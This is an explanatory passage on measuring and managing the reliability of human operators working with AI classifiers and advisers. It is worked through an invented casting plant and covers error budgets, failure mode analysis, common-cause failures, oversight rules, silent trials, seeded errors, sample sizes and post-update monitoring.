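Fewer than 300 tests solve the problem of wrong overrides. With high dependence, the plant still misses the target because it never tests the 110 errors that the inspector accepted. A more accurate test wouldn't help much. The plant would have to make the inspector's judgement more independent, for example by having the inspector answer before seeing the classifier's result, or reduce the classifier's error rate from 2 to about 1.7 per cent. The plant can then write that 1.7 per cent into a contract with the supplier as the classifier's share of the budget.

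The fallback also needs a share of the error budget. If the classifier is out of service for 1 per cent of castings and inspectors working alone are wrong on 5 per cent of those, outages account for about five errors per 10,000 castings. The plant should measure that 5 per cent with inspectors who normally work beside the classifier, because their unaided skill may have faded. If the figure is too high, the plant can hold castings until the classifier returns. A control room usually can't postpone its work, so its fallback has to start immediately.

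### Listing the ways to fail

An event tree includes only the failures somebody thought of. Engineers search for others with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), going through a system part by part and asking how each could fail, why, how anyone would notice and what would limit the harm. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI at four levels. A failure can occur in a technical component, in the loop of steps the system runs through, in the conduct of an AI agent that exceeds its authority, or in the network and governance around it.

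The example of a maintenance assistant shows why checking components one at a time isn't enough. The software retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong even though no component seems to have failed when examined alone.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the interface between the operator and the AI. The analyst draws each as a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks whether the AI's output could be inaccurate, biased, variable or unstable, express its uncertainty badly, or become unreliable near the AI's design limits. The analyst also asks whether the operator might not use the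 output, or might use it in a way the designer did not intend. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Their worked case is an invented AI that recommends landing sequences to air-traffic controllers. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. If the controller can't understand a recommendation in time, they may learn to ignore the AI, or may follow advice that nobody has understood.

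Applied to the casting line, the two methods could produce a table like this one.

| Part | Failure | Possible cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | More errors than in testing | New supplier or lamp | Errors on a fixed set of reference castings | Retest, and send new castings to inspectors |
| AI | Wrong with high confidence | Poor calibration | Errors above 95% confidence | Recalibrate, or withhold advice |
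| Interface | Verdict keeps changing | Score close to the threshold | Several verdicts on one casting | Require a clear change in score before the verdict switches |
| Interface | Advice takes too long to read | Too much detail | Late decisions | Shorten it, and test it at line speed |
| Operator | Accepts everything | Workload or excessive trust | Hardly any overrides | Limit the caseload, and train on known failures |
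| Operator | Ignores the advice | Earlier advice was useless | Same decisions with and without the AI | Fix the advice before retraining the operator |

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case before giving an AI system more autonomy. The case states the system's intended function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the measures, the test evidence, the monitoring and the limits of the claim. The evidence expires when something relevant changes, such as the prompt or the model, and engineers must then retest whatever the change might affect.

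Neither method has yet been shown to prevent failures. Larwood and colleagues illustrated theirs on an imaginary airport. Pan and colleagues filled in a reliability case for 479 occasions on which self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode, and used it to track how often this happened per mile. That exercise tested the statistics but not the failure list, and it missed hazards in which nobody took over. They describe their recommended controls on information, memory and action as sound practice whose effect on reliability in the field has not been measured. Such lists take little effort to make and may reveal a failure that nobody had considered. That justifies making one, but not reducing an estimated failure rate because of it.

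### One cause, many failures

An event tree for a single plant can also leave out the risk that every plant will fail at once. Suppose a company runs 20 plants and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious classifier failure. The company can cope with two at a time. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more in a year is about 0.1 per cent. If all 20 plants run the same model and every serious failure comes from a fault in that model, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 20 fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the chance of more failures than the company can handle is ten times higher in the second.

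Adding a second AI to check the first runs into the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their failure rates unless there is evidence that they are independent. Reliability engineers often estimate common causes with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each component fails with probability q,

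P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Two AI checkers that each fail on 2 per cent of cases would fail together on 0.04 per cent if they were independent. With β at 10 per cent, they would fail together on 0.23 per cent, nearly six times as often, and 86 per cent of those joint failures would come from the common cause.

Shared data can lead an operator and an AI to make the same errors even if they never communicate. If the plant trained its classifier on its inspectors' past decisions, the classifier may have learned to pass the cracks that they habitually pass. Testing it against those decisions would hide the fault, because they contain the same errors. The plant needs to test it on some castings whose condition has been established in another way, such as by cutting them open.

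A misleading display can defeat the operator's check even when the classifier is right. If the screen shows the previous casting's photograph beside the current verdict, the inspector may reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one. The probability of operator error then rises on both operator branches of the event tree, at every plant with that version of the software. Improving the classifier would not fix this, but a serial number on the photograph and the casting would let the inspector notice the mismatch.

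Bye raises the possibility of less visible links. AI that helps design or maintain a plant may introduce hidden faults, which operators must handle when they surface. If the same model also advises those operators, it may fail to recognise a fault it helped create. A company can limit these risks by using different models for design and operation, updating one plant before the rest, and keeping a previous version ready. These precautions cost money and make the plants harder to manage, so they deserve most attention where many simultaneous failures would be much worse than the same number spread over several years.

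### What the nuclear methods leave open

Bye is fairly optimistic that analysts can still use existing human reliability methods to study an operator who works with AI. Most modern methods start from the person's role, and Bye argues that this role matters more than whether conventional automation or AI supports it. But Bye also asks whether engineers can analyse the AI separately or must treat the team as one system, how they would know that a system is truly confined, and whether AI will bring common causes of failure that nobody has thought of. Like Bainbridge, Bye worries that people who only monitor may be unable to intervene.

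The argument about roles is more convincing for the structure of an analysis than for its numbers. An operator who checks a diagnosis has to detect, understand and decide, whatever produced the diagnosis. But the available error rates come largely from people working with conventional plant equipment, and a language model can produce a fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis. Bye also points out that language models can invent things, while some other machine-learning systems give repeatable outputs that engineers can partly validate as they would ordinary software.

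*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the operator's error risk continuously and adjusting the AI's guidance to it. The system, designed for nuclear control rooms, maps written procedures onto the screens and simulates the operator's perception, memory and movements to predict how long each step will take. A language model estimates the chance of a cognitive error from IDHEAS-ECA's factors. A "safety gate" combines the estimates into one probability and compares it with a threshold. Below the threshold, the AI may help with minor steps such as moving between screens. Above it, the AI may only suggest actions, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

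The gate keeps a mistaken AI from acting while the operator is overloaded. But it requires the operator's approval when the operator's estimated chance of error is highest. A reliability analysis should use a higher probability of wrongful approval at those moments, so the approval is a weaker barrier than it seems. Calling in a second operator or delaying the step, where the plant allows it, might give more protection.

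Xiao and colleagues describe a very small trial in which three graduate students each spent 20 to 40 minutes on a reactor simulator, although a later passage refers to six participants. They report that the system's predicted times closely matched the recorded ones and that its workload estimates agreed with the participants' questionnaires. These results don't show whether operators make fewer errors with the system.

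### Who should have the final say

Bye concludes that AI should not act on safety systems or in a plant's control loop without human oversight and control. One argument for this is that some of the designers' assumptions always turn out to be false, so someone has to handle situations nobody planned for. Bye cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of what can happen when faith in technology leads to people being overlooked. In both crashes, software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The pilots were formally in command, which shows that an operator with final authority also needs the information, controls and time to use it.

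The other main argument is accountability. When a decision harms someone, a person who made it can explain it and face the consequences. But an operator who had ten seconds and a misleading display may take the blame for a failure that began with the designers. Bye asks whether there can be oversight "without human insight". An organization can be held accountable without a person approving each decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues include among recent AI failures, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, though no employee had approved it.

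The case against giving humans authority by default rests on measured reliability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, describes effective oversight as reducing the frequency and severity of harms, including those that human intervention introduces. By that standard, the operator in the high-dependence example doesn't provide effective oversight on routine cases, because the operator adds more errors than they remove. The framework also treats oversight as one layer of risk management that can't address every risk.

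Test results alone can't settle the dispute, because they come from foreseen cases. In the example, giving the operator final authority causes eight extra errors in 10,000 cases. If the operator also prevents one unforeseen failure in those cases, the authority is worthwhile as long as that failure would have been more than eight times as harmful as an ordinary error. If such a failure occurs only once in a million cases, it would have to be more than 800 times as harmful. A reactor failure could easily be that harmful, but a garden tool failure probably couldn't. Nobody can measure the frequency of unforeseen failures in advance, so people who agree on every measured error rate can still disagree about who should decide.

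A designer can avoid part of the disagreement by splitting authority. An inspector could always be free to hold a casting, but need a test or a colleague's agreement to release one that the classifier has flagged as cracked. The inspector can then still respond to something unforeseen, and the most harmful wrong overrides, those that release a cracked casting, have to pass a second check. This works only where stopping is safe, which rules out cases such as a pilot in flight.

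Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. As appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The article generally does not require a person to approve every decision. It also sets no maximum error rate, so a company could give people all of these abilities and still have a human–AI pair that performs worse than the AI alone.

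The requirement does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches. Both would confirm the same false match 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but 5.5 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.55) at THERP's high level of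 dependence. An organisation that shows the second checker the first one's verdict may therefore lose much of the benefit of having a second person.

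## Testing the pair and watching it in service

A reliability analysis gives a plant estimates, such as a 10 per cent chance that an inspector misses an AI error. Four tests can replace these estimates with measurements. In rising order of risk, they are replaying past cases, running simulator trials, running the AI during normal work with its advice hidden from operators, and releasing it in stages. Replays and hidden runs mainly test the AI. Simulator trials and staged release also test how the operator and AI work as a pair, because operators see the advice and respond to it.

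### From replay to staged release

A replay tests the AI on past cases with known answers. It measures the AI's error rate with little effort and, if operators originally judged those cases without AI, shows how much their errors overlap with the AI's. It can't measure the pair's error rate, because those operators never saw the AI's advice. The old answers also need checking. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI disagreed with the people who did the same job, the people were wrong nearly half the time. A replay that treated their answers as correct would have overstated the AI's error rate.

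Simulator trials let operators respond to wrong advice without harming anyone. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive-care physicians treat a mannequin on a simulated ward. In each of six scenarios, the physician chose doses of two drugs for a patient with sepsis, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. The physician then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe. Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92 per cent of the unsafe ones.

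Physicians on a real ward would probably stop fewer than 83 per cent of unsafe recommendations, because the study's unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the advice was unsafe, and the physicians knew that nobody had tested the AI on live patients. If only 2 per cent of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the study, they would stop 166 of the 200 unsafe ones and about 2,840 safe ones. Some of those 2,840 decisions might be reasonable, since nobody knows the best dose for each patient.

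A simulator trial should include errors that are hard to notice. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36 participants in which an AI agent wrote code that was correct, visibly failed its checks, or passed them despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. A trial that planted only visible failures would overestimate the catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that the operator corrects). Asking operators how confident they felt wouldn't reveal the problem.

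A trial should also separate errors that operators adopt from the AI from errors they would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* did this by running its AI in the unassisted consultations too, hidden from the physicians. When the AI's leading suggestions were wrong, physicians who could see them gave a matching wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for those who couldn't. Without the hidden run, a reader might have attributed the whole 55.8 per cent to the AI. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

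In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the AI runs unseen on live cases. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, specifies a frozen AI whose output clinicians can't see. A silent trial shows how accurate the AI is on local cases, how many alarms it would raise, and whether the data arrive in time. But it can't show how operators will use the advice. In a silent trial described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, hiding the output eliminated the risk of automation bias, so the trial couldn't measure that bias.

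Silent trials are now common in medicine but not standardised. A review cited by *STEP* found 75 of them in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that their methods varied greatly and clear guidelines were lacking. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) warns that a successful silent trial doesn't by itself justify going live.

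A silent trial is more useful to someone designing a pair if the participants make their final decisions before asking the AI. Five nurses and five junior doctors did this in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024). If the researchers also establish the right answers, they can build the error table for live cases. However, the participants in this trial could consult a senior physician before deciding, so some of the decisions were not theirs alone.

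In a staged release, a few operators start using the AI while the rest work as before. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the healthcare provider Penda Health showed AI alerts to one group of clinicians and ran the same AI for another group with the alerts hidden, so that it could compare how often each group's decisions triggered an alert. Staff who watched clinicians at work also found that slow computer systems were delaying the advice, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for stopping such a release in advance. A small release can reveal a common problem like slowness within days, but finding rare failures takes far more cases.

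### How many cases a test needs

The precision of a measured catch rate depends on how many AI errors operators face, not on how many cases they handle. If c is the catch rate and n the number of AI errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / n)

A sample of 96 AI errors is enough to estimate the share the person catches with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, even if that share is 50 per cent, which requires the largest sample. An AI that errs on 2 per cent of cases makes about 96 errors in 4,800 cases.

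| Aim | AI errors needed | Ordinary cases if the AI errs on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points | 96 | 4,800 |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | 385 | 19,000 |
| Four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% | 355 in each period | 18,000 in each period |

Someone also has to establish the true answer in all of these cases, because an AI error that the inspector misses looks like agreement. A more accurate AI needs a longer test because it makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, reaching the 10-point margin takes about 19,000 cases. Even 100 errors give little information about individual inspectors, since 20 inspectors would face only five each.

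When a test of n cases finds no failures, the rule of three puts the true failure rate below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 clean cases leave an upper limit of about 1 per cent. One failure in those 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule to deciding when to stop checking an AI's drafts. If checking is worth the time whenever more than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error, a user needs to check 352 drafts without finding an error before stopping. The drafts must be of the same kind, because a clean record on easy drafts is weak evidence about hard ones.

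### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong case or wrong piece of AI advice that a plant places in the workflow to see whether anyone catches it. If the plant puts 100 wrong labels among 2,000 castings, it can measure the catch rate as precisely as it would with 5,000 ordinary castings, and it doesn't need to determine the true state of the other 1,900.

Airports have seeded errors in live work for years by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Many countries require this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that security officers at one airport caught 88 per cent of the projected threats. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below the minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

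The seeds have to look real, or operators learn to spot the seeds instead of the threats. In that study, 51 officers rated 600 projected images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in trays and 8 per cent for those on bags. A plant can avoid much of this problem by using its classifier's real past mistakes as seeds.

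Seeded errors should also be as hard to notice as real ones. In a test of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29 per cent of seeded errors that were two points from the correct rating and 55 per cent of those four points away. They revised their own ratings about equally often after wrong AI output (21 per cent) and correct output (17 per cent). A test should therefore record the operator's final decision as well as whether they noticed the seeded error.

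Seeding makes operators more alert, which is partly its purpose. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, so projected threats help keep officers ready to report one. But a catch rate measured while 7 per cent of labels are wrong may not hold when only 2 per cent are. To rely on the measured rate, the plant should keep seeding at a steady, low frequency. Operators should know that seeds exist but not which cases are seeded.

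A seed must never affect a real outcome. The software should block any action on a seeded case, reveal the seed as soon as the operator decides, and then show the case again with the AI's real advice. If the seed is a physical casting, the plant should count it in and out. In a hospital, seeding archived cases is safer than attaching wrong advice to a patient awaiting treatment.

### Stress-testing people under unreliable advice

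Seeds test how operators handle occasional errors while the AI's general quality stays the same. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test that changes the quality on purpose. The experimenter makes the AI less accurate, changes the uncertainty it reports, or changes the kind of errors it makes, while keeping the task as constant as possible. The protocol fixes six things in advance:

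1. the human performance to protect, such as diagnostic accuracy
2. a baseline from before the change, on comparable cases
3. the change in the AI
4. how long to observe people afterwards
5. measures that help explain the result, such as confidence, response time and how often people accept advice
6. performance when the AI is right, so that people who ignore all advice don't appear to do well

The test divides performance in each period by the baseline to get p, and then calculates

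largest loss = 1 − lowest p

performance retained = 1 − average shortfall of p below 1

Recovery is the time until performance returns to a chosen share of the baseline, such as 90 per cent, and stays there. When wrong advice is only occasional, testers take the cases the AI got wrong and compare people's answers before and after the advice.

Liu has tried the method only on existing data, from five public studies with 1,074 participants. In a chess study with 30 trials, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent after trial 20. Participants chose good moves 69.6 per cent of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8 per cent in the next five and 32.8 per cent in the last five. Their performance fell by as much as 70 per cent from the baseline and averaged 38.5 per cent of it over the ten trials after the change. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's advice showed no comparable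 drop.

The score combines the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice. Suppose an inspector is right 50 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with a good AI. If the AI fails and the inspector immediately ignores it, accuracy returns to 50 per cent, and the test records a loss of 29 per cent even though the inspector did nothing wrong. A plant should therefore also measure unaided accuracy, because only a fall below that level shows that the bad advice did harm.

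In another study, participants' accuracy fell from 51 to 34 per cent when an AI gave them wrong advice about art. Participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. In a logical-reasoning study, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately but didn't improve their decisions when the AI was wrong. Liu examined the datasets while developing the method, so a new experiment, planned in advance, would be a stronger test of it.

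### How far an aid must decline before people notice

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on declines smaller than the chess AI's severe collapse. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75 or 90 per cent of the time. After at least 60 training trials at that level, the aid's accuracy either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. During the next 100 trials, participants checked each answer and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable. Each participant did this in 12 scenarios, which also differed in whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms.

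The detection threshold is the fall at which an estimated half of participants would have pressed the button by a given trial.

| Trials since training | Threshold, aid initially 75% right | Threshold, aid initially 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The experiment tested no fall larger than 10 points, so the thresholds above 10 are extrapolations. The thresholds for the two aids differed clearly only from trial 80 onwards, when people needed a larger fall before they reported the aid that had started out better.

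The lower threshold for the 75 per cent aid doesn't mean that people judged it more accurately. The published model implies that a typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a failure by trial 100 even if the 75 per cent aid hadn't changed, compared with 9 per cent for the better aid. For a five-point fall, the chances were 68 and 55 per cent respectively.

People did about as well with the 90 per cent aid as they would have by simply counting errors. If errors fall at random, a rule that reports a decline after 15 or more errors in 100 trials gives a false report 7 per cent of the time and detects a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent 54 per cent of the time. The main limit is that 100 cases contain little evidence, and real AIs err less often than these aids did. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise in errors from 2 to 3 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of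 a false alarm, a plant needs about 1,400 cases with known answers. No single inspector can keep that count in their head, so the plant should pool results across inspectors and monitor them by computer.

### What to log

For every case, the log should record the operator's first judgement, the AI's advice and confidence, the final decision, the time taken, the outcome, and how the plant established that outcome. It should also identify the operator and the model version and, for a language model, include the prompt. These entries are enough to sort cases into the eight correctness patterns described earlier and to calculate the following measures.

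| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Final decisions right ÷ cases the AI got wrong |
| Wrong-override rate | Final decisions wrong ÷ cases the AI got right |
| Abandoned judgements | Right first judgements given up ÷ right first judgements where the AI was wrong |
| Uncaught errors | Cases where the AI and the final decision were both wrong, per 1,000 |
| Checking time | Median time, separately for accepted and rejected advice |

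Acceptance alone is as hard to interpret as the silent approvals in code review. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about AI drafts that clinicians barely edit.

A larger problem arises when the plant learns the outcomes of some decisions but not others. Suppose a classifier passes 40 cracked castings and the inspector rejects 20 of them. The plant cuts open every rejected casting, so it finds all 20 cracks. The other 20 castings go to customers, who report cracks in five. The plant therefore records 20 catches out of 25 known AI errors, a catch rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

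A random sample of accepted castings, which the plant already needs for feedback to inspectors, also corrects this bias. If the plant tests one in 20, each cracked casting it finds counts as 20. But if 20 of 9,000 accepted castings are cracked, a sample of 450 will contain one on average and often none. The plant can test more of the castings that are more likely to have been wrongly accepted, such as those with low AI confidence or an unusually quick acceptance, and weight each result by one divided by that casting's chance of selection. Seeds avoid the problem because the plant already knows the correct answer for each one.

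Outcomes can also be misleading when a decision changes them. If an AI warns that a patient is deteriorating and treatment stops it, the log may record the warning as a false alarm. A useful AI can then seem to be getting worse. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole process with and without the AI, ideally by random assignment.

### Triggers and updates

A falling catch rate isn't always a reason to act. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, but uncaught errors stay constant until checking stops being worthwhile. A worker who trusts the AI too much finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that a drafting AI made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let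 a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none.

The most important trigger is the number of uncaught errors, weighted by harm. The catch rate and the checking time help explain why that number has changed. Staff at a plant might agree on these triggers before release.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One inspector catches fewer than 80% of 50 seeds | Retrain and retest that inspector |
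| Uncaught errors exceed their budget | Add a second inspector or a physical test for more castings |
| The AI exceeds its agreed error rate on one type of casting | Withdraw its advice for that type |
| The model changes without notice, or a serious failure has no known cause | Withdraw the AI and use the planned fallback |

Scoring an individual inspector takes a reasonable number of seeds. An inspector whose true catch rate is 88 per cent has an 8 per cent chance of scoring below 80 per cent on 20 seeds and a 3 per cent chance on 50. There is little experience to draw on in choosing the exact limits. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, change and retire AI models in routine use.

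As Pan and colleagues warn, test evidence is no longer valid once the model or its prompt changes. This is true even if the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the old version was wrong on 200 of 10,000 past cases, and inspectors caught 70 per cent of those errors, leaving 60 uncaught. The new version is wrong on only 150 of the same cases, but the old version got 90 of those right. If inspectors catch 70 per cent of the 60 familiar errors but only 30 per cent of the 90 new ones, 81 go uncaught. A change to a language model's source documents can have the same effect.

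Before releasing an update, the plant should run past cases through the old and new versions and list the errors that only the new one makes. If these are few and harmless, a short silent trial may be enough. Otherwise, the plant should add examples of these errors to the inspectors' work to measure whether inspectors catch them, and release the update in stages.

### One month's log

In this invented example, a supplier updates the classifier on 1 April. The plant still gives every casting an ultrasonic test after the inspector's decision, so it knows all the outcomes and no cracked casting leaves the building. March is included for comparison.

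| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Castings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI errors | 400 | 250 |
| AI errors caught | 300 (75%) | 125 (50%) |
| AI errors uncaught | 100 | 125 |
| Wrong overrides | 200 | 75 |
| Final decisions right | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Cracked castings the AI called sound | 40 | 50 |
| Inspector's first judgement of these was "cracked" | 32 | 38 |
| Inspector's final decision on these was "cracked" | 30 | 20 |
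| All cracked castings passed by the pair | 15 | 32 |
| Median time per casting | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the pair did better in April. Total errors fell from 300 to 200, but the pair passed 17 more cracked castings while rejecting 117 fewer sound ones, so April was worse if a miss does more harm than about seven false alarms. The share of the AI's errors that inspectors caught could have fallen to 60 per cent without more getting through, but it fell to 50 per cent. That fall is too large to be chance, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 17 to 33 percentage points.

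Before seeing the AI's answer, inspectors recognised 80 per cent of the cracks that it missed in March and 76 per cent in April, so there is little sign that they lost skill. In April, however, they gave up at least 18 of their 38 correct judgements after seeing its answer, which helps to explain what went wrong. More practice at finding cracks would not solve this. The plant should take four steps instead.

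1. Keep the ultrasonic test on every casting, even if it had planned to stop.
2. Go back to the March version and replay April's castings through both. More misses and fewer false alarms suggest that the supplier moved the classifier's threshold, which may be easy to reverse.
3. Show inspectors the cracks they recognised and then passed, and tell them which kinds of crack the new version misses.
4. When full testing eventually ends, keep testing every casting that the inspector first calls cracked and the AI calls sound. If there were 338 of these in April, including the 38 with cracks, 338 tests would catch 38 of the AI's 50 misses instead of 20.

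The plant can try the April version again once inspectors reliably catch its misses. In March, ten AI misses went uncaught. To let through no more than that, inspectors would have to catch at least 40 of the April version's 50 misses, or 80 per cent. A test with 100 seeded misses should therefore require at least 87 catches, because inspectors whose true catch rate was 80 per cent would score that high only about one time in 20.
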